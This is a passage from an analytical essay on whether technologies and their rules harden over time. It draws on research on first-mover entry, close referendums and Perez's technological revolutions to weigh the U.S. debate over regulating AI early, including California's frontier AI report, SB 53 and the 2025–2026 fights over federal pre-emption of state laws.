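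Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied how long the first seller of each of 46 major innovations had the market to itself. The average time before competitors began to enter fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

Agarwal and Gort measured how soon a market opened to competitors, so their finding does not establish that windows now close ten times as fast. It could equally mean that early choices have become less binding, because a first seller who faces rivals after three years has less time to impose a design than one who faces none for thirty. The way the waits were measured may also exaggerate the decline. A study published in 2001 could hardly have observed a 33-year wait for a product introduced after 1967, so leaving out products that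 still had no competitors would make recent waits look shorter. This probably does not explain the whole decline, which is very large.

### Laws that barely passed

It is harder to measure how long a law's effects last, because a law that survives may simply be popular. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff looked only at close votes to separate the effect of passing a law from the effect of public support. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces the abstract of the study, which follows more than 800 state policies put to American referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing.

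A proposal that wins 50.4 per cent of the vote has almost the same support as one that wins 49.7 per cent, and rain on polling day might have reversed either result. Across hundreds of such votes, the narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike on average, except that the winners became law. If more of the winners than the losers are in force decades later, the vote is the likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity because they look for a jump in outcomes at the threshold for passing.

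Freitas-Groff found that just under 80 per cent of policies that had barely passed were in force a century after the vote, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed. Supporters had got that second group of surviving policies through later. If passing a policy never makes it less likely to exist later, then about 40 of every 100 close votes decided whether the policy was in force a century later. About 40 of the other policies would have been in force whichever way the vote went, and about 20 would not have been in force either way.

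Most of the losing proposals that eventually passed did so within the first few years or decades, after which the gap between winners and losers shrank much more slowly. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method on local votes about preserving land. They found that places where a proposal barely failed later held about half a referendum more, on average, than places where one barely passed, so supporters try again after some losses but not all.

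The effects of elections also last a long time, but much less than a century. *Long-term consequences of election results*, which uses a similar research design, finds that who won a seat affected how its holder voted for more than a decade in the US House of Representatives and more than two decades in the Senate.

Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. The study found no sign that policies build up their own support over time. At least for this kind of law, that counts against Pierson's argument that the winners of an early contest use their gains to protect the rule that favoured them. Policies that drew more news coverage before the vote also persisted less, so rules about a technology that is constantly in the news might be less durable than average.

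There are other reasons to be careful about applying the result to technology:

- The sample has too few votes on any single subject to reveal whether, say, pollution rules behave differently from the rest.
- Persistence was weaker when politicians could compromise. Bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a diluted form.
- For proposals with more than 55 per cent support, Freitas-Groff estimated that persistence after a century was about a quarter smaller, since such proposals are more likely to pass eventually anyway.
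- A law can remain in force without achieving much, as Australia's age limit did in its first months.

The slowing pace of reversals also looks like hardening, but it could arise even if no law became harder to repeal. For example, a set of 100 laws might include 50 fragile ones, each with a 10 per cent chance of repeal each year, and 50 sturdy ones, each with a 0.2 per cent chance. In the first year the average chance of repeal is 5.1 per cent. After thirty years only about two fragile laws are left, along with 47 sturdy ones, and the average has dropped to about 0.6 per cent. It has dropped because almost all the fragile laws have been repealed, while each remaining law is as easy to repeal as it was at the start.

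Freitas-Groff measured time from the vote, not from the invention of whatever the law regulates, so a law about a fifty-year-old technology might last just as long as one about a new technology. The study is good evidence that a legislature's choice matters for a long time, which makes it more important to get a law right, but it doesn't show that legislatures have to act while a technology is new.

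### Long calm and sudden change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a way to reconcile this persistence with sudden reforms such as the end of airline regulation. For *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they counted news articles and congressional hearings on several subjects over many decades. A small group of officials, legislators and companies usually controlled policy on each subject while nobody else was interested. Policy could change very quickly when outsiders managed to present the subject differently, or took it to a court or committee that the group did not control. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from biology.

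Nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s the industry, the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly congressional committee ran it among themselves, and most press coverage was favourable. Critics later raised safety in licensing hearings, in the courts and in state governments. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The light-water design was still as dominant as before, but demand for new reactors had largely disappeared.

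Baumgartner, Jones and several colleagues then looked for the same pattern in public spending. They calculated how much dozens of categories of the federal budget changed each year after 1947. They found far more tiny changes, and more enormous ones, than they would expect if governments adjusted smoothly to events. In that case, most changes would be moderate and the results would roughly follow a bell curve. The researchers think this happens because politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once, so problems accumulate until one becomes too pressing to leave off the agenda.

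This is strong evidence against the idea that policy moves steadily from open to closed. It is less useful for predicting when an opening will come, because the budget figures do not show whether old programmes change less often than new ones. Baumgartner and Jones's findings offer some support for the view that a later chance will come, but a government that relies on one may have to wait decades.

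### Perez and the late opening

Perez goes further and argues that late openings follow a regular pattern. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) she identified five revolutions since 1771, each a cluster of related technologies that transformed the whole economy. Every revolution has two periods of roughly three decades, separated by what she calls a turning point.

During installation, investors pay for a great deal of experimentation, new companies ruin old ones and governments mostly stay out of the way. The boom grows into a bubble. According to passages that Ben Thompson quotes in his newsletter Stratechery, the bubble cannot last because income becomes so concentrated among the rich that too few people can afford what the new industries could produce in bulk, and because share prices stop reflecting the real value of companies. A crash follows, and then a recession.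 Social pressure builds, and governments combine reforms that people had proposed piecemeal during the boom. If the reforms are good, the second period, deployment, becomes a "golden age" in which profitable companies spread the technology widely and most people benefit.

| Revolution | Starting event | Turning point in the 2002 book | Years from start to turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's cotton mill, 1771 | 1793–97 | 22 |
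| Steam and railways | Test of the *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | 1848–50 | 19 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steel plant, 1875 | 1893–95 | 18 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | 21 |
| Information and telecommunications | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | From 2001 | 30 |

Perez's clearest example is mass production. The stock market crashed in 1929, twenty-one years after Ford introduced the Model T. Much of what people associate with the age of the car came later, including the welfare state, mass home ownership and the suburbs. She told Lebdioui (2025), in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, that the leading governments made major changes in three areas before each golden age. They set a direction for the new technology and equipped the state to pursue it. They restrained monopolies and steered finance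 back towards production. And they spread the gains through welfare, education, health and infrastructure.

She also stresses how much was still undecided at that point. Democracies with welfare states, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union all built economies on mass production. If mass production could support such different societies a quarter of a century after the Model T, its early years had not settled the most important questions about it.

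This only partly contradicts Winner, who was writing about particular machines and structures, while Perez was writing about institutions that govern a whole economy. They can both be right about the car. Government policy after 1945 determined how many families could afford a suburban house and a car, but American cities had given drivers priority on their streets about twenty years earlier. The late opportunity for change that Perez describes may exist for taxes, finance and welfare but offer little help to anyone who wants to change a technology's design.

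### Where Perez places AI

In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) regards AI as a major innovation within the information revolution rather than the start of a new one, as many people see it, because it depends on the internet and powerful microprocessors. She compares it to plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production. They spread to nearly every industry and destroyed many livelihoods but did not start a revolution of their own. She thinks the present resembles the 1930s, with giant monopolies, populism and a public harmed by decades of disruption. In the 2025 interview, she said it was time for the state to return and steer the technology, including AI.

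She still expects trouble in the markets first. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she said in a Financial Times column that The Irish Times reprinted as *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025).

Crashes are common. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026), an investment newsletter, describes Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea found about 200 booms that required large-scale physical construction, and three in four ended in a bust. Share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. Like the booms that went bust, the AI boom relies on outside money, much of it debt, but Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They did not examine whether governments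 rebuilt anything after the busts, which is the part of Perez's theory that matters here.

Even on Perez's account, a crash is not enough to produce reform. She complains that governments answered the crashes of 2000 and 2008 with cheap money and left the financial system much as it was. Congress did tighten accounting rules in 2002 and bank regulation in 2010, but neither law changed how the internet worked.

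### The trouble with the dates

Critics mostly object that Perez's turning point keeps moving. In the 2002 book it began with the dot-com crash, implying that a golden age might soon follow. In 2019 she wrote that the world was still at the turning point, after two financial frenzies and no golden age. Her website's *Interviews and Podcasts* list includes a 2011 talk that placed the world in the middle period before the internet's production boom, a 2017 conversation about whether a golden age was near, and a later interview suggesting that the coronavirus could bring one about. The turning points in the table lasted between two and fourteen years, but by her reckoning the current one was still going after about 25.

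Thompson thought the simpler reading was that the golden age had already happened. After 2001, billions of people came online, and the best investments were in established companies such as Apple and Google that could reinvest their own profits, much as Perez's theory predicts for deployment. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) also asked whether deployment was still to come or already under way. *29 June 2022. Innovation* (Just Two Things, 2022) tells Perez that her model still works but that she has misjudged which phase the present is in, though its writer felt "a bit presumptuous" saying so.

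Perez admits that this installation period and turning point have lasted longer than any before them. The *Articles and Blogs* page of her website summarises a 2022 post that gives six reasons for the delay. Three concern the nature of the information revolution and three its circumstances, chiefly China and a global financial system detached from production. These may well be good reasons, but she offered them after the delay had occurred, and a government cannot use a theory to decide when to act if the theory is compatible with a delay of any length.

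The older dates are also imprecise. In the 2025 interview, she dates the golden age of the steel revolution from 1871 to 1914, so it begins four years before the steel plant that started the revolution. She was probably using the conventional dates of the Belle Époque, since she puts that revolution's recession in the 1890s in the same interview. Still, the imprecision matters because there are only four completed cases, and each turning point is defined partly by the golden age that follows it.

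The timeline for AI depends heavily on the choice of starting date, and so on the question in the title of Battelle Media's *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025). If AI belongs to the revolution that began in 1971, the time to rebuild institutions is now or already past. If the release of ChatGPT in 2022 began a new one, the intervals in the table would put the turning point between 2040 and 2052.

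### The missing measurement

None of these researchers measured how hard a single technology was to change at different ages. Entry rates, the survival of laws and the size of budget changes are all related to that difficulty, but each can also change for other reasons.

To measure how long early choices last, researchers would need to pick technologies when they first went on sale and specify in advance some changes to each, such as adding a safety device, altering a default setting or transferring ownership. They would then record at regular intervals who had proposed those changes, how long each took, what it cost and who paid.

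Studying only completed changes would give a misleading answer, because people tend to attempt only what they can afford. Suppose the possible changes to a technology cost from $1 million to $10 million when it is five years old, and from $5 million to $50 million when it is twenty. The average cost rises fivefold, from $5.5 million to $27.5 million. But if nobody attempts a change costing more than $10 million, the average cost of the changes people actually make rises only from $5.5 million to $7.5 million, so the hardening would be almost invisible in the records.

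The best remedy would be to find cases in which an outside authority imposed the same change on systems of different ages. Researchers could compare countries that required the same car safety feature at different stages of car adoption, or railways that changed gauge after ten, thirty or fifty years. They would also have to separate the effect of age from that of size, since older systems usually have more users. If the total bill doubles while the number of users quadruples, the change becomes more expensive for a government but cheaper per person.

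For software, some of the necessary records already exist. Browser makers such as Mozilla keep public logs of proposed changes, and the IETF archives its debates about internet standards, so a researcher could work out how long comparable changes took in 1996, 2006 and 2016. The logs would not include the burden on websites that had to adapt to each change, which was most of the difficulty with third-party cookies.

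## How do the two sides of the AI debate use the history of the internet?

Nobody has measured how quickly AI is becoming harder to change either, so people who argue about AI policy tend to reason from past cases, very often the internet. Some think the United States regulated the internet too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Others think it was right to regulate lightly, because it ended up with the world's leading internet companies. Both sides are partly right about the history, but they often have different decades in mind.

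### The California report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers whose AI models cost more than $100 million to train. He also asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting document was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its writers took no position on any particular bill, but they used the internet as a case study in why governments should act early. Their argument runs as follows:

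1. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, so they built in little security.
2. Experts gave warnings. An article from 1976 counted 339 computer crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make computers more secure.
3. In 1988 the Morris worm spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of the machines on the internet. The authorities prosecuted Morris but did not require any lasting improvement in security.
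4. Many more companies and users came to depend on the network. By 2002 the flaws were locked in, and "the opportunity to secure the foundational infrastructure had passed."
5. AI systems are now being connected to one another and built into infrastructure, so governments should see that safety is part of their design before the same thing happens.

The early designers did leave serious gaps, most notably in routing, but Bommasani and colleagues chose weaker evidence. The 1976 article was about operating systems, the software that runs a single computer, so its remedies would not have changed the network's protocols. The holes that the Morris worm used were not in the protocols either. And the web became mostly encrypted long after the opportunity had supposedly passed.

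Morris was convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress had passed in 1986, two years before the worm. Bommasani and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat his trial as an example of courts filling a gap because lawmakers had not acted. Congress's failure was narrower and is more useful to learn from. It had made it a crime to attack a computer, but had not made software companies responsible for selling insecure products.

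For the claim about 2002, the report cites a paper by David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, and three colleagues. They described how many groups with conflicting interests now used the network. They advised designing systems so that these conflicts could turn out differently in different places without rebuilding the network. This advice is closer to Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can undo than to the idea that designers must get everything right at the start.

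### Two kinds of window in one argument

Bommasani and colleagues use "policy window" both for a period when a design is easy to change and for a moment when a government is ready to act. In the 1970s the internet's design was still easy to change, but hardly anyone in Congress had heard of it. The worm later put security on the front page of *The New York Times*, the sort of event that opens a policy window in Kingdon's sense. By then, though, some 60,000 computers were using the same protocols, which made the design harder to change.

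The government did use the opening in 1988 to fund an emergency response centre. To show that the government missed a larger opportunity, the report would need to name a security standard or bill that was ready at the time but that policymakers rejected, and it does not. The cookie standard of 1996 would have been a better example, because a written alternative existed and the browser makers ignored it.

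Confusing an AI design that is becoming harder to change with an open policy window affects the advice, because California could face either situation without the other. In the first, a government needs to find out which parts of the design are becoming harder to change and how fast, while in the second it needs a finished bill.

The choice of cases also limits what they can prove. Bommasani and colleagues say that they concentrated on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, which leaves out the times when early regulation failed or made no difference. The draft received more than 60 comments, and some commenters similarly complained that it described policy successes but few policy failures. Seat belts, one of the successes in the final version, also fit poorly with the advice to act early, because the federal government did not require them until nearly sixty years after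 the Model T.

### The loss figures

Bommasani and colleagues write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually". In the next sentence they put losses to consumers at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP a year. One per cent of American GDP was about $187 billion in 2016, so "millions" is far too low.

The percentages come from *Cybercrime Losses* (Thomas, 2020), a study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Thomas put businesses' losses for 2016 at between $167.9 billion and $770.0 billion, based on businesses' own estimates. The range does not include losses to consumers.

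The range is so wide mainly because most companies did not answer the survey behind it. NIST explains that the low figure is calculated as if the 77 per cent of 36,000 businesses that did not respond had lost nothing. If they had instead lost as much on average as those that did respond, the low figure would rise to about $730 billion, close to the top of the range, so the true number could be almost anywhere in between.

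Even a precise figure for cybercrime would not measure the cost of a missed window, because different protocols would not have prevented the many crimes that begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee. The report also mentions the theft of millions of federal security-clearance records, discovered in 2015. The intruders used a login stolen from a contractor. To calculate the cost of acting late, someone would have to estimate how much crime there would have been on a better-designed internet and subtract it from the actual total, and nobody has done this.

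### The law that followed

In September 2025, three months after the report appeared, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

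SB 53 follows the report's recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers fairly closely. It does not require outside audits, although the report favoured independent checks. The law makes companies disclose information that a later legislature could use, but it does little to determine how AI is designed, which was the subject of the internet case study. Disclosure may be a better response to Collingridge's dilemma than the one the case study suggests, because it gives lawmakers more information without committing the state to one technical solution.

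### Other calls for early action

Politicians and technologists have made the same argument more briefly. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said at the opening of a Senate hearing in May 2023 that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real. That month, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in *The New York Times* that "we now face another moment of choice." Khan thought existing laws already covered much of what AI companies do, so for her, acting early partly meant enforcing those laws.

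In 2024 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that the biggest mistake with social media was "leaving it as an unregulated space." They were more specific than most about what might go wrong again, naming advertising, surveillance, the rapid spread of harmful material, lock-in and monopoly.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council in September 2025 that "the window is closing to shape AI". He cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as precedents, not the internet. Neither is a good example of a brief window. Countries did not agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, until 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear bomb. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, wrote in *The Guardian* the same month that "the time to decide the governance model for AI was yesterday". Yet in the same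 article he said it was not too late for people to take back the web, then more than thirty years old, so he evidently thinks that delay does harm but that people can still act after it.

These are warnings from people with relevant experience more than evidence. Most are about social media, which developed in the 2000s. Khan explicitly compared AI with the mid-2000s, about ten years after the NSF handed over its backbone. If the important mistakes were made then, the internet's first decade had not settled everything, and there was more time to act than talk of the 1990s implies.

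### The case for light rules

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has argued for over a decade that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show they would cause serious harm. He calls this "permissionless innovation", which is also the title of his 2014 book. The commercial internet is his main example. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, makes a similar argument by comparing the American and European economies. He says they were about the same size in the early 1990s. America's is now about 50 per cent larger, and he gives technology much of the credit.

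In its strongest version, the argument is that nobody knew in the mid-1990s which online businesses would work, so a regulator would have had to guess. Congress and the Clinton administration let companies experiment instead, and in its 1997 Framework the administration asked the private sector to lead. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the law professor Anupam Chander argued that Section 230, the copyright rules of 1998 and weak privacy law all helped American internet companies, because a small firm could host other people's material without fear that one lawsuit would ruin it. Europe and East Asia had many capable engineers but stricter laws. The United States then produced Google, Amazon and Facebook, while Europe produced few companies of comparable size.

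Later research supports the claim that rules can discourage new products. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied apps in Google's store before and after the GDPR took effect. They found that about a third of the available apps left the market and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but apps that later become popular also start with few users. Advocates of restraint can reasonably say that the public never sees this loss, because the missing apps were never built.

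It is harder to show that light rules explain the American lead as a whole. Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started before the end of 1995, and Google started before October 1998, the deadline for European countries to put the 1995 privacy directive into national law. Some of those countries already had privacy laws, but the directive itself came too late to explain why the first big internet companies were American. The United States also had one large market with a common language, far more venture capital, and government-funded research networks. China also fits the theory poorly. It controlled the internet tightly and still produced Alibaba and Tencent, though it also shielded them from American competitors.

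Cruz's comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the gap reflects the strength of the dollar. After adjusting for prices, the two economies are roughly the same size, although the European Union has over 100 million more people. A 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, supports Cruz better. It found that outside the technology sector, Europe's productivity had grown about as fast as America's over twenty years. But Draghi blamed Europe's divided markets and shortage of investment as well as its regulations.

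It is also hard to call the 1990s a time of restraint, because Section 230 was an early and bold law. It changed who could sue whom, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Congress passed it within about a year of the web's first commercial success, and it has lasted thirty years. So the best evidence for light rules is also evidence that a legislature can make an important and lasting decision while a technology is young. Thierer and Cruz disagree with Khan and Schneier more about what such a decision should be than about whether early decisions matter.

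The two sides also draw on different periods:

| Who | Part of the history | What they think happened | Advice for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Network security, 1976 to 2002 | Designers left out security and it became too late to add | Build in safety and transparency early |
| Khan, Blumenthal, Schneier and Sanders | Social media from the mid-2000s | Congress let a few companies grow without rules | Enforce old laws and pass new ones |
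| Berners-Lee | The web from the 2000s | Companies took control from users | Decide quickly, but reclaim the web too |
| Thierer and Cruz | Online commerce in the 1990s | Light rules let American firms lead | Keep rules few and national |

Both accounts could be true. Light rules may have helped Amazon in 1995 and left Congress badly prepared for Facebook in 2010.

### The fight over state laws

In the United States, this disagreement has mostly become a fight about whether federal law should override state law, which is called pre-emption. In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would stop states from making new AI rules. Supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. Spending $1 million on lawyers and paperwork would take a tenth of the revenue of a company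 that earns $10 million a year, but a ten-thousandth of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. The argument is weaker against laws like SB 53, which spare small companies from the heaviest duties.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Cruz tried to save a version in the Senate by tying it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were seeking support for similar wording.

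President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would also lose access to some broadband funds. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had passed more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, so it had the most at stake.

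The order could not repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the objections of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center. He wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

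Colorado was an exception. It had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Colorado replaced its law after two years, which is some evidence against the form of the hardening argument that opponents of early rules often make, that mistakes in those rules will be permanent. But the law had little time to build up supporters, and its opponents had a lot of money and the federal government on their side.

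The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal regulation could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency had no power to override state law.

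In Congress, meanwhile, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). On 23 July they turned part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Developers' duties under the bill would depend on their size and would include publishing information about their models, undergoing independent audits and reporting incidents. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

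The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and apply their general laws. But much of what SB 53 does falls within the three restricted areas.

In the Senate, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a stronger bill. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. A power to block products is much stricter than the light rules of the 1990s, yet Cruz was one of the negotiators. Overriding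 state laws and regulating lightly are separate choices, although their supporters have often presented them together.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats won the November elections and will hold both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

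Later in November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while one state allowed 5 days and another allowed 30, a federal floor would give developers 5 days in the first state and 15 in the second. A ceiling, which most supporters of pre-emption want, would give them 15 days in both. Deadlines are easy to compare, but other rules may not be. Somebody would have to decide whether a state law with different requirements was "more protective", an issue Broadband Breakfast raises.

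### What the internet suggests about pre-emption

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is the closest precedent for a temporary ban on state rules. For three years, it barred state and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Many people think the permanent ban was good policy, but this history is a reason to doubt that a three-year override of state AI laws would end on schedule. By then, companies would have organised their business around the override and would lobby to keep it.

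Privacy law shows what states can do when Congress leaves them free to act. In 2018 California passed a general privacy law, which Congress had never done, and about twenty states have since passed their own, of varying strength. If Congress had banned state privacy laws in the 1990s, this late correction would have required another act of Congress. Pre-emption can therefore remove one way to change a technology's rules later. But websites that serve the whole country now have to follow many different privacy laws, and supporters of a single AI standard want to avoid the same situation for AI.

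Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco to make a related point. In 1966 a federal rule required cigarette packs to carry a mild warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". It also stopped states from requiring stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones that South Dakota legislators had proposed. An early federal law that is too weak can be worse than none, at least for people in states that would have gone further.

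### The Industrial Revolution instead

Some participants prefer a much older comparison. When John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, replied in July 2026 to "We Must Act Now", a letter by other economists, their exchange was about the Industrial Revolution rather than the internet. Cochrane had already argued in a 2024 essay, *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax*, that nobody has ever correctly foreseen the social and political effects of a major technology, so people who want to regulate AI in advance are claiming knowledge they cannot have.

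That is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. It is a serious objection to any detailed plan for the future of work or democracy, but it is less convincing for harms that people can already identify. The opponents of leaded petrol in 1925 knew that lead was poisonous without having to predict the future of society.

The Industrial Revolution gives some support to each side. Living standards in Britain eventually rose far above their 1771 level, and a government that had tried to prevent the disruption might have prevented those gains too. But for several decades ordinary workers' wages grew much more slowly than the economy, and Parliament did not pass a factory law with paid inspectors until 1833, some sixty years after Arkwright's first mill. The reform worked despite coming late, but it could not help the children who had worked in the mills before then.

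### Inevitability and the Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined what witnesses and senators told one another at the start of the American debate. The material was six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. Then Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators adopted. Three stood out:

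- *AI will bring enormous benefits.* Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of one day fighting climate change and curing cancer, while admitting that current systems could not do so. Blumenthal later listed cures for cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that caution.
- *AI is inevitable.* William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.
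- *AI is a national project.* Witnesses and senators described light regulation as the American way, and heavier regulation as European or Chinese.

Leach quotes enough testimony to show that senators did repeat these ideas. It is less clear that they learned them from the industry, since politicians were praising American innovation long before 2023. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which overstates the industry's share, although it was the largest group. Leach writes in one place that 21 people testified and in another that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The paper's list has 21 names, and only eight are labelled solely "tech industry". Adding three people with mixed labels, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes eleven, and adding two who had left the industry makes thirteen. Several of those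 five were there to criticise AI companies.

Leach points out that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but also said it was fragile enough for strict rules to hold it back. These claims contradict each other unless the witnesses meant that AI will develop somewhere in the world whatever Congress does, but that strict rules could drive it out of the United States. That position depends on how easily AI companies can move and how far behind other countries are. Calling AI "inevitable" tends to obscure these questions of fact.

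The claim that AI's course is inevitable also conflicts with the claim that there is a window for changing it. If nobody can change the course of AI, there is no window and no reason to hurry. Blumenthal took both positions. He wanted Congress to act before it was too late, but said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

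One way to reconcile the two is to separate whether a technology arrives from the form it takes. By 1920 Americans were probably going to drive cars whatever Cincinnati decided, but it was still possible to limit how fast the cars could go. Similarly, a senator can think that AI is here to stay and still care about who owns it, what it records and who pays when it causes harm. It is a mistake, though, to go from saying that AI is inevitable to treating one company's product or business model as inevitable too. Google treated one business model as inevitable in 2009 when it referred to "the economic model of the internet."

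### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the dispute is about how much of America's lead in technology came from light regulation, a factual question that better evidence could help settle. The timing of the first internet companies suggests that Europe's privacy directive mattered less than Cruz implies, while the study of apps suggests that later privacy rules did real harm. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar companies on either side of a change in the law.

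The two sides also disagree about what a regulator could have known, which depends on the harm. Engineers foresaw tracking across websites in 1996, but hardly anyone could have drafted a good law about social media that year. Advocates of early action tend to cite cases like tracking, while advocates of restraint tend to cite cases like social media.

A third dispute is about what becomes hard to change. People who want early action worry that companies will grow too powerful to regulate, while people who want restraint worry that nobody will repeal bad rules once they are passed. History offers examples and counterexamples for both worries. Colorado replaced its AI law in two years, but Congress has kept its ban on taxing internet access since 1998. Apple restricted tracking, but the government could not separate Google from DoubleClick. Nobody has counted enough cases to say which problem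 is more common.

The cost of having many different state laws could also be measured in principle. Companies could report what they spend to comply with each law, broken down by company size, and someone could check whether that spending falls when states copy one another's laws.

Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Both sides accept that the United States ended up with several of the richest companies in the world, a great many free services and very little privacy online. Thierer thinks the benefits outweigh the lack of privacy, and Schneier does not. Research on the 1990s can't settle that disagreement, because it depends on how much privacy a useful free service is worth. Cruz cares a lot about whether the leading companies are American, while Berners-Lee cares more about whether individuals control their own data.

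The two sides also disagree about which mistake is worse. A government that regulates too early may delay a cure or a cheaper product, and the people who would have benefited will never know. One that regulates too late may allow injuries that no later law can undo. Two people could agree on how likely each harm is and still choose differently, because only one gives unseen losses as much weight as visible ones.

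## How far does AI resemble the early internet, and what has already hardened?

The lessons of the 1990s apply to AI only if the two technologies harden in similar ways. Both came into wide use within a few years, before legislators had written many rules for them. But AI needs far more money and scarcer equipment, and its funding came from different sources. Companies can also change a chatbot after release much more easily than engineers could change the internet. Some of these differences should make AI harden faster than the internet did, and others more slowly.

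### Public and private foundations

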